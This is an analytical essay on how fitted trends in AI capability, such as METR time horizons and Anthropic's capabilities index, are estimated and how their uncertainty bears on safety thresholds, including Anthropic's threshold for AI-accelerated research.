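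The formula gives the most influence to systems released far from the average date. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the 15 frontier systems in METR's data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The three oldest account for 72 per cent of the sum in the denominator, so a fit over the whole period depends heavily on them.

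### Start dates and task suites

When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 systems, none of them from before 2023. The table shows METR's doubling times before and after this change, with 95 per cent intervals where METR reports them.

| Systems released | First suite | Version 1.1 | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
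| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The whole-period figure hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that it is robust. METR had no new results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the three points that most influence the slope, so it reused their old horizons.

The later trends became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older systems and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and the estimate for GPT-5, released 877 days later, rose from 138 to 214 minutes. A line through these two systems alone would give a doubling time of 188 days on the old suite and 148 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

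The start date matters more than the suite. METR estimates a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. At the three rates in the last column, a horizon of that length would grow to 19, 37 and 93 hours in a year. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about four months for 2024 and 2025 together, and three months for 2025 alone. A fit that starts later may describe current progress better, but it includes fewer systems.

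The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar instability in cybersecurity. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer systems, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then significantly outperformed even the faster trend.

These differences affected forecasts. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes an earlier forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but the forecast was set higher in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours by February.

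### Which errors change the slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the slope of the fitted line. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried.

An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test one such bias, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. They would finish faster than typical professionals, so the recorded times for the longest tasks would be too short. Suppose the recorded time is right for one-minute tasks, but eight-hour tasks should count as 12 hours, with the error growing smoothly in between. The true log horizons would then be about 7 per cent larger than the estimates, and the true doubling time would be about 6 per cent shorter.

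METR mistakenly penalised the slope of its success curves, which made the doubling time look slightly too short. According to METR's *impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting this cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier ones by less. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling. A 131-day doubling time implies about eight doublings between early 2023 and early 2026, so the correction lengthens the doubling time by roughly 4 per cent.

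The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could matter more, because a small gain in ability can move a system through that range. METR's estimates rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later. Part of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore come from how ability translates into minutes on METR's tasks. The flat stretch cannot explain growth beyond 30 minutes, where it ends.

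Changing the definition of success can change the trend entirely. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length at which the success curves of AI systems and people cross, and gets a doubling time of 1.9 months, against 6.8 for METR's definition over the same period. This measure has to speed up as AI systems approach human reliability. If log-odds of success are a − b·log t for the AI system and a′ − b′·log t for people, the curves cross at

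log t = (a − a′)/(b − b′)

As b approaches b′, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point grows without bound, even if the system's success rate on any given task improves only slowly.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Exponential growth in anything measurable may eventually stop, so critics often suggest that an apparent exponential is the lower part of an S-curve. A logistic trend with ceiling K is

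y = K/(1 + e^(−r(d − d₀)))

where r is the early growth rate and d₀ is the date of the inflection, when y reaches half of K. Long before d₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential x = K·e^(r(d − d₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

y/x = 1/(1 + e^(r(d − d₀))) = 1 − y/K

The logistic curve is therefore below its matching exponential by exactly the fraction y/K. The next table applies this to a trend with an early doubling time of 131 days.

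| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time | Time until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 132 days | 29 months |
| 10% | 10% | 146 days | 14 months |
| 25% | 25% | 175 days | 7 months |
| 50% | 50% | 262 days | none |

Individual horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a 1 per cent gap between the exponential and logistic curves is too small to detect. Averaging ten systems, each with an independent error of up to a factor of two, would still leave a standard error of about 11 per cent, as large as the shortfall at a tenth of the ceiling. A doubling time of 146 days would also lie well inside METR's interval for the trend since 2023. The gap is even harder to detect in practice, because fitting an exponential to logistic data gives a slightly lower slope, which absorbs part of the gap.

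The estimated ceiling is therefore very unstable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. A 12-hour horizon would be 10 per cent below the exponential if the ceiling were 120 hours, and 1 per cent below if it were 1,200 hours. The interval is too wide to distinguish the two. METR gives this instability and the absence of any sign of slowing among its reasons for not fitting a logistic trend. That absence rules out ceilings close to the horizons already measured, but not ones ten or a hundred times higher.

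### Four trajectories that fit equally well

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss tested several shapes of growth. METR first estimates each system's horizon and then fits a trend to those estimates. Moss instead fitted everything together in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions to give a probability distribution for each parameter. The model estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every system, and assumes that ability follows a smooth curve over time, with a random deviation for each system. Moss used METR's version 1.1 results up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

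Moss tried four curves for ability. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, because ability in this model is proportional to the logarithm of the horizon. A quadratic curve lets growth accelerate, a power law allows either acceleration or slowing, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. The table gives each curve's average forecast for the date when systems reach a 50 per cent horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95 per cent credible intervals. (The longer horizon is one that forecasters at AI Futures have linked to automated coding.)

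| Curve for ability | Fitted parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

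The three growing curves reach a one-month horizon on dates up to ten months apart, and a 125-year horizon on dates up to two and a half years apart. The linear curve's doubling time was 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's figure.

A month in these forecasts appears to mean a calendar month of about 720 hours. Counting back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling then gives a horizon of about 5 hours in February 2026, which matches METR's estimates. Using a working month of 167 hours would give only about 1 hour. The linear forecast for reaching a working month is about nine months earlier.

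Moss compared the fits with a leave-one-out score, which adds up the log probability that a curve gives to each result when that result is left out of the fit. The best and worst curves differed by about 6 points. Averaged over more than 3,000 pairs of system and task, the gap is about 0.2 per cent in the probability of a typical result.

However, this score is a weak test of the trajectory. If the analyst leaves out one result at a time, the system's other results stay in the fit and largely determine its estimated ability, whichever curve describes growth over time. A stricter test would leave out every result from the newest systems and predict their abilities from the older ones. With only about a dozen systems, that test might not distinguish the four curves either, but it would measure how well they forecast.

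METR staff replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would fit the earlier trend poorly. They guessed that the linear curve and a power law with slight acceleration would fit best over the whole period. Moss then refitted all four curves to METR's old and new data combined, and the scores differed by at most about 3 points. The longer record therefore did not clearly favor any curve by this measure, though Moss noted a kink around the start of the version 1.1 data that is hard to fit with a single smooth trend.

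The data constrain the trajectory a little. In the power-law fit, Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential. This finding applies only to the power law, because the saturating curve, which slows down later, fitted about as well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimate hardly moved from the prior assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

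### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They present their curves as a competing hypothesis rather than a rigorous forecast and accept that continued exponential growth is plausible.

Their simplest fit is a logistic curve through the horizons of the 15 frontier systems, with its inflection at 6 June 2025. METR estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so the implied ceiling is about 200 minutes. The curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

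That comparison favours the logistic curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, which their logistic fit was chosen to minimise. METR instead minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in squared minutes, a 20 per cent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon counts about 40 times as much as a 100 per cent overestimate of GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon. The fitted curve therefore follows the newest systems closely and depends little on whether early growth was exponential.

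A more elaborate model treats recent progress as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here b is the capability of the base model, and r, which applies only to reasoning models, is the contribution of training it to reason step by step. Ge and colleagues tried logistic curves, exponentials and splines as the link functions for b and r. They also proved that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves keeps growing fast until the last inflection and then levels off, so a series of separate breakthroughs can look like one long exponential.

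With logistic links, the inflection was in November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The average squared error was 204, against 512 for splines and 2,875 for exponential links. The high error for exponential links is not good evidence against exponential growth. With γ₂ close to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's single exponential, which had an error of 340, so it could have done at least as well. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the pass and fail results, with priors, rather than minimising the squared error used in the comparison. They acknowledge that the different fitting criteria make the comparison unfair.

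The priors may also have affected the plateau. For the logistic and exponential links, every parameter had a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, and both γ₁ and γ₂ had to be positive. The logistic ceiling is γ₁(1 + γ₂). If the fit was in minutes, as the reported errors were, the prior median for this ceiling is below one hour, and the prior probability of a ceiling above 12 hours is less than 1 in 1,000. The same prior would be much looser in hours, so the choice of units could determine the ceiling where the data barely constrain it.

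Later measurements contradict the simple logistic curve. METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes on the old suite, although the interval started at 110 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval was 5 hours, well above 200 minutes. The alternative analyses that shorten this horizon most still put it above 5 hours.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. If both curves pass near Codex-Max's 173 minutes, they predict a horizon of roughly 4 hours for February 2026, so Opus 4.6 was probably ahead of both. The reasoning term can at most double after the inflection in June 2026, so the forecast horizon can little more than double from then on. By May, METR was already warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

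METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially five months after the predicted inflection, although systems remained weaker on tasks that require judgement. This counts against the predicted plateau, but not against the idea that growth depends on a series of breakthroughs, because an analyst could fit the new data by adding a third technology with its own logistic curve.

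### Testing for a breakpoint

A straight trend line has two fitted parameters, the intercept and the slope. Letting the slope change once adds a parameter for the size of the change and, unless the analyst knows the date beforehand, another for when it happens. Letting the line jump as well adds one more. Version 1.1 has 11 frontier systems, so a straight line leaves nine degrees of freedom (data points minus fitted parameters). A line with one slope change at an estimated date leaves seven.

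Extra parameters improve the fit even when the trend has not changed. Two useless parameters would on average remove two-ninths, or 22 per cent, of the squared error around a straight line fitted to 11 points. Searching for the best break date can remove more, because the analyst keeps whichever date best fits the noise. If ten possible dates each independently had a 5 per cent chance of showing a false break, the chance of at least one false break would be 40 per cent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

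A change in slope is also much harder to measure than the slope itself. If the systems are evenly spaced in time and the slope changes midway through the period, the standard error of the change is four times that of the single overall slope. An analyst who knows the overall growth rate to within 20 per cent therefore knows the change only to within about 80 per cent of that rate.

A fair test would work as follows:

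1. Choose the date from outside evidence, such as the release of the first reasoning model, or include the search for a date in the test.
2. Simulate many sets of horizons from a straight trend with realistic errors, run the same search on each, and count how often the improvement is as large as in the real data.
3. Resample the tasks for all systems together and refit the whole trend, because one unusual task can shift several systems at once.
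4. Compare the break with a single jump and with a smooth curve, which may fit equally well.
5. Predict systems released after the analysis.

Starting a fit in 2024 implicitly adds a breakpoint there, since it allows a new slope and discards all earlier data. An analyst who picks that date because growth looks faster afterwards should therefore apply the same test as for an explicit breakpoint.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on a break of this kind, but in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than in time horizons. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

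The ratio depends on the earlier slope as much as on the later one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20 per cent higher than the rate measured in that period, the ratio would drop from 1.9 to about 1.6. Overall, METR judges the ratio to be between 1.3 and 3, a wider range than the fitted interval.

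The fitted trend also depends on which systems are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public systems alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. Unreleased systems that METR examined do not fit that account. After a single jump, the next year would bring about one year of progress at the old rate, whereas a lasting change in slope would bring 1.9 years' worth. The evidence that separates these cases comes from inside Anthropic, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

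### Where the fits agree

In all these trends, the best systems' horizons rose from a few minutes in early 2023 to several hours by the end of 2025. METR's estimated doubling time is also shorter on both suites when the fit starts later, which is consistent with Moss's kink. The exact doubling time is less certain, with estimates ranging from 89 to 196 days on the newer suite alone.

The curves agreed about the past but diverged soon after the data ended. Only the exponential trend keeps the doubling time constant over the next several years. Each doubling takes less time than the one before under the quadratic curve, and more time under a logistic curve. Three of Moss's curves put a one-month horizon between late 2027 and late 2028, but the saturating curve almost never reaches it, and its predictive score was about as good. One logistic curve, fitted to the horizon in minutes, gave a ceiling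 of around 200 minutes, which the systems measured since have passed.

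## Using fitted numbers in safety thresholds

A safety threshold commits a developer or government to act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release, once some number passes a set value. How much a fitting error matters depends on the kind of number.

Some thresholds apply to a directly measured quantity, such as training compute or the share of tasks a model passes. Others apply to a fitted level, such as a time horizon of 160 hours, which depends on the tasks and on the shape of the success curve. A threshold on a fitted slope, such as a doubling in the pace of progress, compares levels at different dates, so an error that shifts every level equally cancels out, but an error in the newest level has a large effect on the slope. A policy can also use a forecast date, for example by requiring safeguards before the trend reaches 160 hours. That date depends on the level, the slope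 and the trend continuing.

Direct measurements can be wrong too. Anthropic tested how much its models could speed up the training of a small language model, but ran the test on several types of processor. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Claude Mythos Preview's measured speed-up rose from 42 to 61 times on one fixed processor. Repeating the test corrected the error, but an error in a fitted curve is rarely so easy to correct.

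The best-known threshold on a measured quantity is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can calculate training compute from 6ND before training starts, without fitting a curve. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model reaches the threshold at about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. But compute is a proxy for capability, and the rule works only if the relationship between them is stable. For a model the size of PaLM, dividing the budget better between size and data was equivalent to using 4 times as much compute, so a model just under the threshold can be more capable than an older one above it. Longer reasoning at the time of use weakens the relationship further, because it improves results without adding training compute. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability,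 legislators would have to move it, and deciding how far would require a fitted relationship between compute and capability.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research, which could let each model speed up the development of the next. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace.

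The acceleration test sets a threshold on a slope and restricts which causes of a steeper slope count. If Anthropic doubled its pace by hiring more people or buying more chips, that would not count.

To track the pace, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic takes each model's best-scoring configuration, leaves out models that did not advance its frontier, and fits one line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it. The slope ratio is

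r = (points per year after the breakpoint) / (points per year before it)

Shifting the whole index or stretching it evenly does not change the ratio r, because both slopes change by the same factor. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, repeats a claim that Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. An error of this kind would affect a threshold on the score but not one on r.

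### A slope ratio from 1.86 to 4.3

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three frontier models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with it at Opus 4.6. The earlier slope hardly changed, so almost all of the difference between the ratios came from the later one.

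The only new model after Opus 4.6 was Mythos Preview, which came about two months later. Because that period is so short, one extra point in Mythos Preview's score adds 6 points a year to the later slope and about 0.4 to the ratio. In June, Anthropic gave the best version of Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Moving the score from one end of that interval to the other, with all other scores fixed, would change the ratio by about 2.5. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because the models share many benchmarks and their errors are partly correlated.

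The interval is wide because the index has few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, just as METR has few tasks long enough for the strongest systems. Anthropic considers benchmark selection its greatest source of uncertainty. It tested the ratio by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and described the result as relatively stable. However, it also concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. The threshold depends on this size, which was therefore less well established than the bend's direction.

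### Anthropic's reasons for not attributing the bend to AI

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. External reviewers received more detail, but other readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

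Anthropic also pointed out that a model's score reflects research done with earlier models. Even if AI had caused the bend, Mythos Preview's predecessors would have been responsible, and Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in later models. This is correct, but it also means a threshold on the slope triggers at least one model too late.

The argument from productivity is less secure. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, since research also needs compute. It estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much productivity uplift. Suppose that the pace rises as a fixed power e of productivity. If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold gain in productivity, then

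e = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by a factor of 1.3. Todd estimates instead that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would speed progress up by a factor of 1.2, which implies an e of 0.39. A fourfold gain then gives a factor of 1.7, and a sixfold gain is enough for a doubling. Todd doubts that staff were really four times as productive, so this does not show that Anthropic had crossed the line. It does show how strongly the answer depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

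By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated their own gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express. Depending on which of the two exponents is used, that gain implies a pace either 1.6 times as fast, which is below the threshold, or 2.6 times as fast, which is above it. METR considered these survey answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that its follow-up was biased, because it checked only the positive claims and could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

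### From a single jump to a change of slope

With only one model after a breakpoint, a faster trend looks the same as a single jump. Data from later models can distinguish them, and Anthropic changed its interpretation as those models arrived. Mythos and Fable models with the same number are the same model with different safeguards, so one score covers both.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Result on Anthropic's index | Anthropic's interpretation |
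|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Slope ratio of 1.86 to 4.3 | Upward bend, not caused by AI |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 1.0 point above the old line | On the old trend |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | Old trend, shifted up |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | One-time jump at Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Slope ratio of 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Change of slope |

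In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated the earlier trend at 13.6 points a year and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, a lead of about five months. Opus 4.7 was within the earlier trend's margin of error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview's lead came from its greater size, so the jump might not repeat.

Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview by nine weeks and scored 2.4 points higher than Preview's best version. The old trend of 13.6 points a year predicted a gain of 2.3 points over that period, and twice that rate predicted 4.7. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued at a higher level and that the result was inconsistent with compounding acceleration. The point estimate supports this, but the interval for Mythos 5 was 8 points wide, so a doubled slope would have been hard to distinguish from the old one after nine weeks.

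In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the jump as a one-time event. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points more than Mythos 5 after 12 weeks, or about 11 points a year. The two scores are comparable only if they come from the same fit of the index. When Anthropic added new evaluation data, its estimate for Mythos 5 dropped from 161.3 to 159.5. Subtracting Mythos 5's June score from Mythos 5.1's September score would have given a gain of only 0.7 points, or 3 points a year.

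The interpretation reversed within three months. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November finding that a change of slope now describes the trend better than a one-time jump. The estimated ratio was 1.88, with 32 of 100 refits giving 2 or more. The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Infobae reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7, and that METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

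The November interval may be too narrow. In the earlier cards, each refit of the index used a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. As with the Chinchilla intervals, sampling 80 per cent without repeats would make the interval about half as wide as it should be. If Anthropic sampled this way in November, doubling the width to correct for this gives an interval from about 1.4 to 2.8, and about 40 per cent of refits would reach 2.

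### How much the fit counted

Anthropic uses the trend mainly to rule out acceleration caused by AI. It reasons that AI cannot be speeding up progress much if overall progress has not sped up, but that any speedup would need further investigation to find its cause.

The most important factor in Anthropic's decision in April was its daily use of Mythos Preview, which did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. This was a qualitative judgement by the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software.

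Anthropic gave the trend more weight when it was reassuring. An upward bend led to an investigation, whereas an unchanged slope was used as direct support for the conclusion. In June and September, Anthropic based its decision on its staff's experience and the absence of a dramatic acceleration in the index and its other internal measures. This difference in treatment is reasonable for a test meant to rule something out, but only if the test would probably have detected a real acceleration. It might have missed one, because the models were a few months apart and the intervals were 8 to 11 points wide.

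The reasoning also assumes that progress would have continued at the same pace without AI. In September, Anthropic wrote that its use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If research is becoming harder, the index could show no acceleration even as AI provides a growing share of the progress and the company comes to depend on it to maintain its pace.

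Outside critics have disagreed with Anthropic in both directions. Todd thought the most plausible explanation for the jump with Mythos Preview was a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute. Todd also noted that Anthropic had been behind other developers and might have caught up. An outside conversion of Anthropic's scores to the public index put Mythos Preview on the industry-wide trend. The conversion starts from the same scores, so it is not independent evidence, but it shows that one company can depart from its own trend while the industry's continues unchanged.

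By November, critics said Anthropic was too slow to recognise an acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up since October 2025. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could not be confident the ratio was below 2, because the estimate was 1.88 and its interval reached 2.28. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's earlier article, also thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

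The condition about the cause makes this harder to settle. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would raise the pace by a factor of about 1.7. At the same share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to double it. Across METR's full range of 1.3 to 3, AI's factor runs from about 1.2 to 2.6.

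The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an update to the prospectus for its planned share sale. Its policy covers acceleration that it either observes or expects, and the update, as quoted by Mowshowitz, said that it expected enough acceleration based on future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic therefore relied on a forecast while the fitted ratio was still below 2, although the threshold had appeared to depend on a measured slope.

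### How errors affect the decision

A forecast date follows from three numbers: the current horizon h, the target H and the doubling time τ. If growth stays exponential, the wait is

T = τ · log₂(H/h)

METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. Reaching 160 hours, roughly a working month, would take 3.7 more doublings. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate for systems since 2023, that would take 490 days, until June 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, the estimate for the period since 2019, it would take 732 days, until February 2028.

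If the true starting horizon is 40 per cent lower, it is 7.2 hours, which is close to Barry's estimate from private tasks only. This adds log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74, doublings and makes the date 97 days later at the faster rate. The choice between the two doubling times moves the date by 242 days.

A threshold on the horizon itself gives the opposite result. If a policy applies to models with horizons above 8 hours, it covers a model at 12 hours but not one at 7.2 hours, whatever the doubling time. The next table compares these two errors for three simple thresholds.

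| Threshold | Every horizon 40% lower | Doubling time 196 days, not 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Level: horizon above 8 hours today | Changes the verdict | No effect |
| Slope: doubling time below 150 days | No effect | Changes the verdict |
| Date: trend reaches 160 hours | 97 days later | 242 days later |

The doubling time matters more as the target gets further away. For a target ten doublings ahead, using a doubling time of 196 days instead of 131 adds 650 days to the forecast, while the lower starting point still adds only 97.

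But 40 per cent is a modest error for a single model. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, the wait is 655 days from 5 hours and 167 days from 66 hours, a wider gap than switching between the two doubling times produces. A forecaster can reduce this error by starting from the fitted trend line, which averages over several models. Errors in the starting point and the trend can also reinforce each other. If a few easy tasks make the newest horizon too long, they raise the starting point and steepen the trend, and both bring the forecast date forward.

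### What fits add, and what they can hide

A fitted trend can give warning before anyone has built a direct test. Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not dramatically accelerate research. By June, its best models were beating the top human thresholds on all but one of the tasks it still reported, so passing them was no longer very informative. Anthropic reports that METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The index still gave a rough estimate, and it had prompted an investigation two months earlier.

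Fits also put results on a common scale, without which policy writers could not easily state how much more capable a new model is than the last one.

The main danger is false precision. A ratio of 1.88 depends on the benchmarks, the models included, the breakpoint and the assumption of straight lines, so it is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that METR's estimate varied with the choice of method by more than its confidence interval shows. The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, so faster growth in scores may overstate progress on research that requires judgement.

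A developer with a reason to stay below a threshold can also choose among defensible analyses. If a rule applied at a ratio of 2, one of the breakpoints Anthropic tried in April would have put the company below the threshold and another would have put it well above. Anthropic published the whole range, so readers can see the ambiguity, but the policy had no rule for turning that range into a decision. A developer also decides which version of a model to release. According to Mowshowitz, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic deliberately weakened the released model to stay below the threshold, but offers no direct evidence.

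Readers cannot check much of this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in METR's report on the ground that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a real risk of openness, but the redactions prevent the public from testing the judgements used to reach a verdict from a fitted ratio.

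### Rules for acting on an uncertain fit

A rule that compares the best estimate with the line treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Let p be the probability that a model is over the line, M the cost of missing a dangerous model, and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better when the expected cost of waiting is higher, so that pM > (1 − p)F, or

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act at any probability above 10 per cent. As a rough illustration, the share of refits at or above 2 in November, 32 per cent, can stand in for the probability that the pace had doubled. Acting was then justified if a miss was more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. The share of refits is not a true probability, since every refit uses the same method, and it does not address whether AI caused the change. But it is a better basis for a decision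 than noting only that the fitted value, 1.88, is below the threshold of 2.

A simple version of this rule is to act whenever the cautious end of a 95 per cent interval reaches the threshold. A developer would then act at probabilities as low as 2.5 per cent, which makes sense if a miss is at least 39 times as bad as a false alarm. By this standard, Anthropic would have acted in November, and probably in April too. The rule encourages better measurement, because a developer can lift the restriction by narrowing the interval. But poor data alone can trigger it, and a developer could avoid acting by reporting intervals that are too narrow, so the policy has to specify how to calculate them.

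A safety margin moves the trigger below the level of real concern by an amount that the developer or regulator fixes beforehand. It should cover both measurement error and growth before the next test. Suppose that the danger begins at a horizon of 160 hours, that a measured horizon may be too low by a factor of 2, and that evaluators test every 90 days. With a doubling time of 131 days, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(90/131), or 1.6, between tests. The trigger should then be

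160 / (2 × 1.6) = 50 hours

A margin is easy to apply and hard to dismiss later, but its reliability depends on how accurate the assumed error and growth rate are. If the doubling time fell to 89 days, the growth factor would rise from 1.6 to 2.0 and the trigger would have to fall to about 40 hours.

A developer can limit its choice of analyses by fixing the specification in advance. For a slope ratio, it would name the benchmarks, the baseline period, the breakpoint and the rule for including unreleased models, and would state what evidence could show that AI was not the cause. It could also register predictions that separate competing explanations. After Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic could have announced that a gain of about 2 points by June would favour a jump and a gain of about 5 would favour a faster trend. This would have made it clear in advance that the measurement was too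 imprecise to decide between them. Benchmarks eventually become too easy, so the rules should also allow the developer to replace them, provided it reports both the old and new sets for an overlapping period.

When a model is near a safety threshold, a direct test can provide evidence that does not depend on extrapolation. Anthropic built one called CoBench, which gives a model a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and asks it to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, so a lower score is evidence that a model cannot replace them. But the scores can be inaccurate. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, possibly because it tended to stop investigating earlier, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

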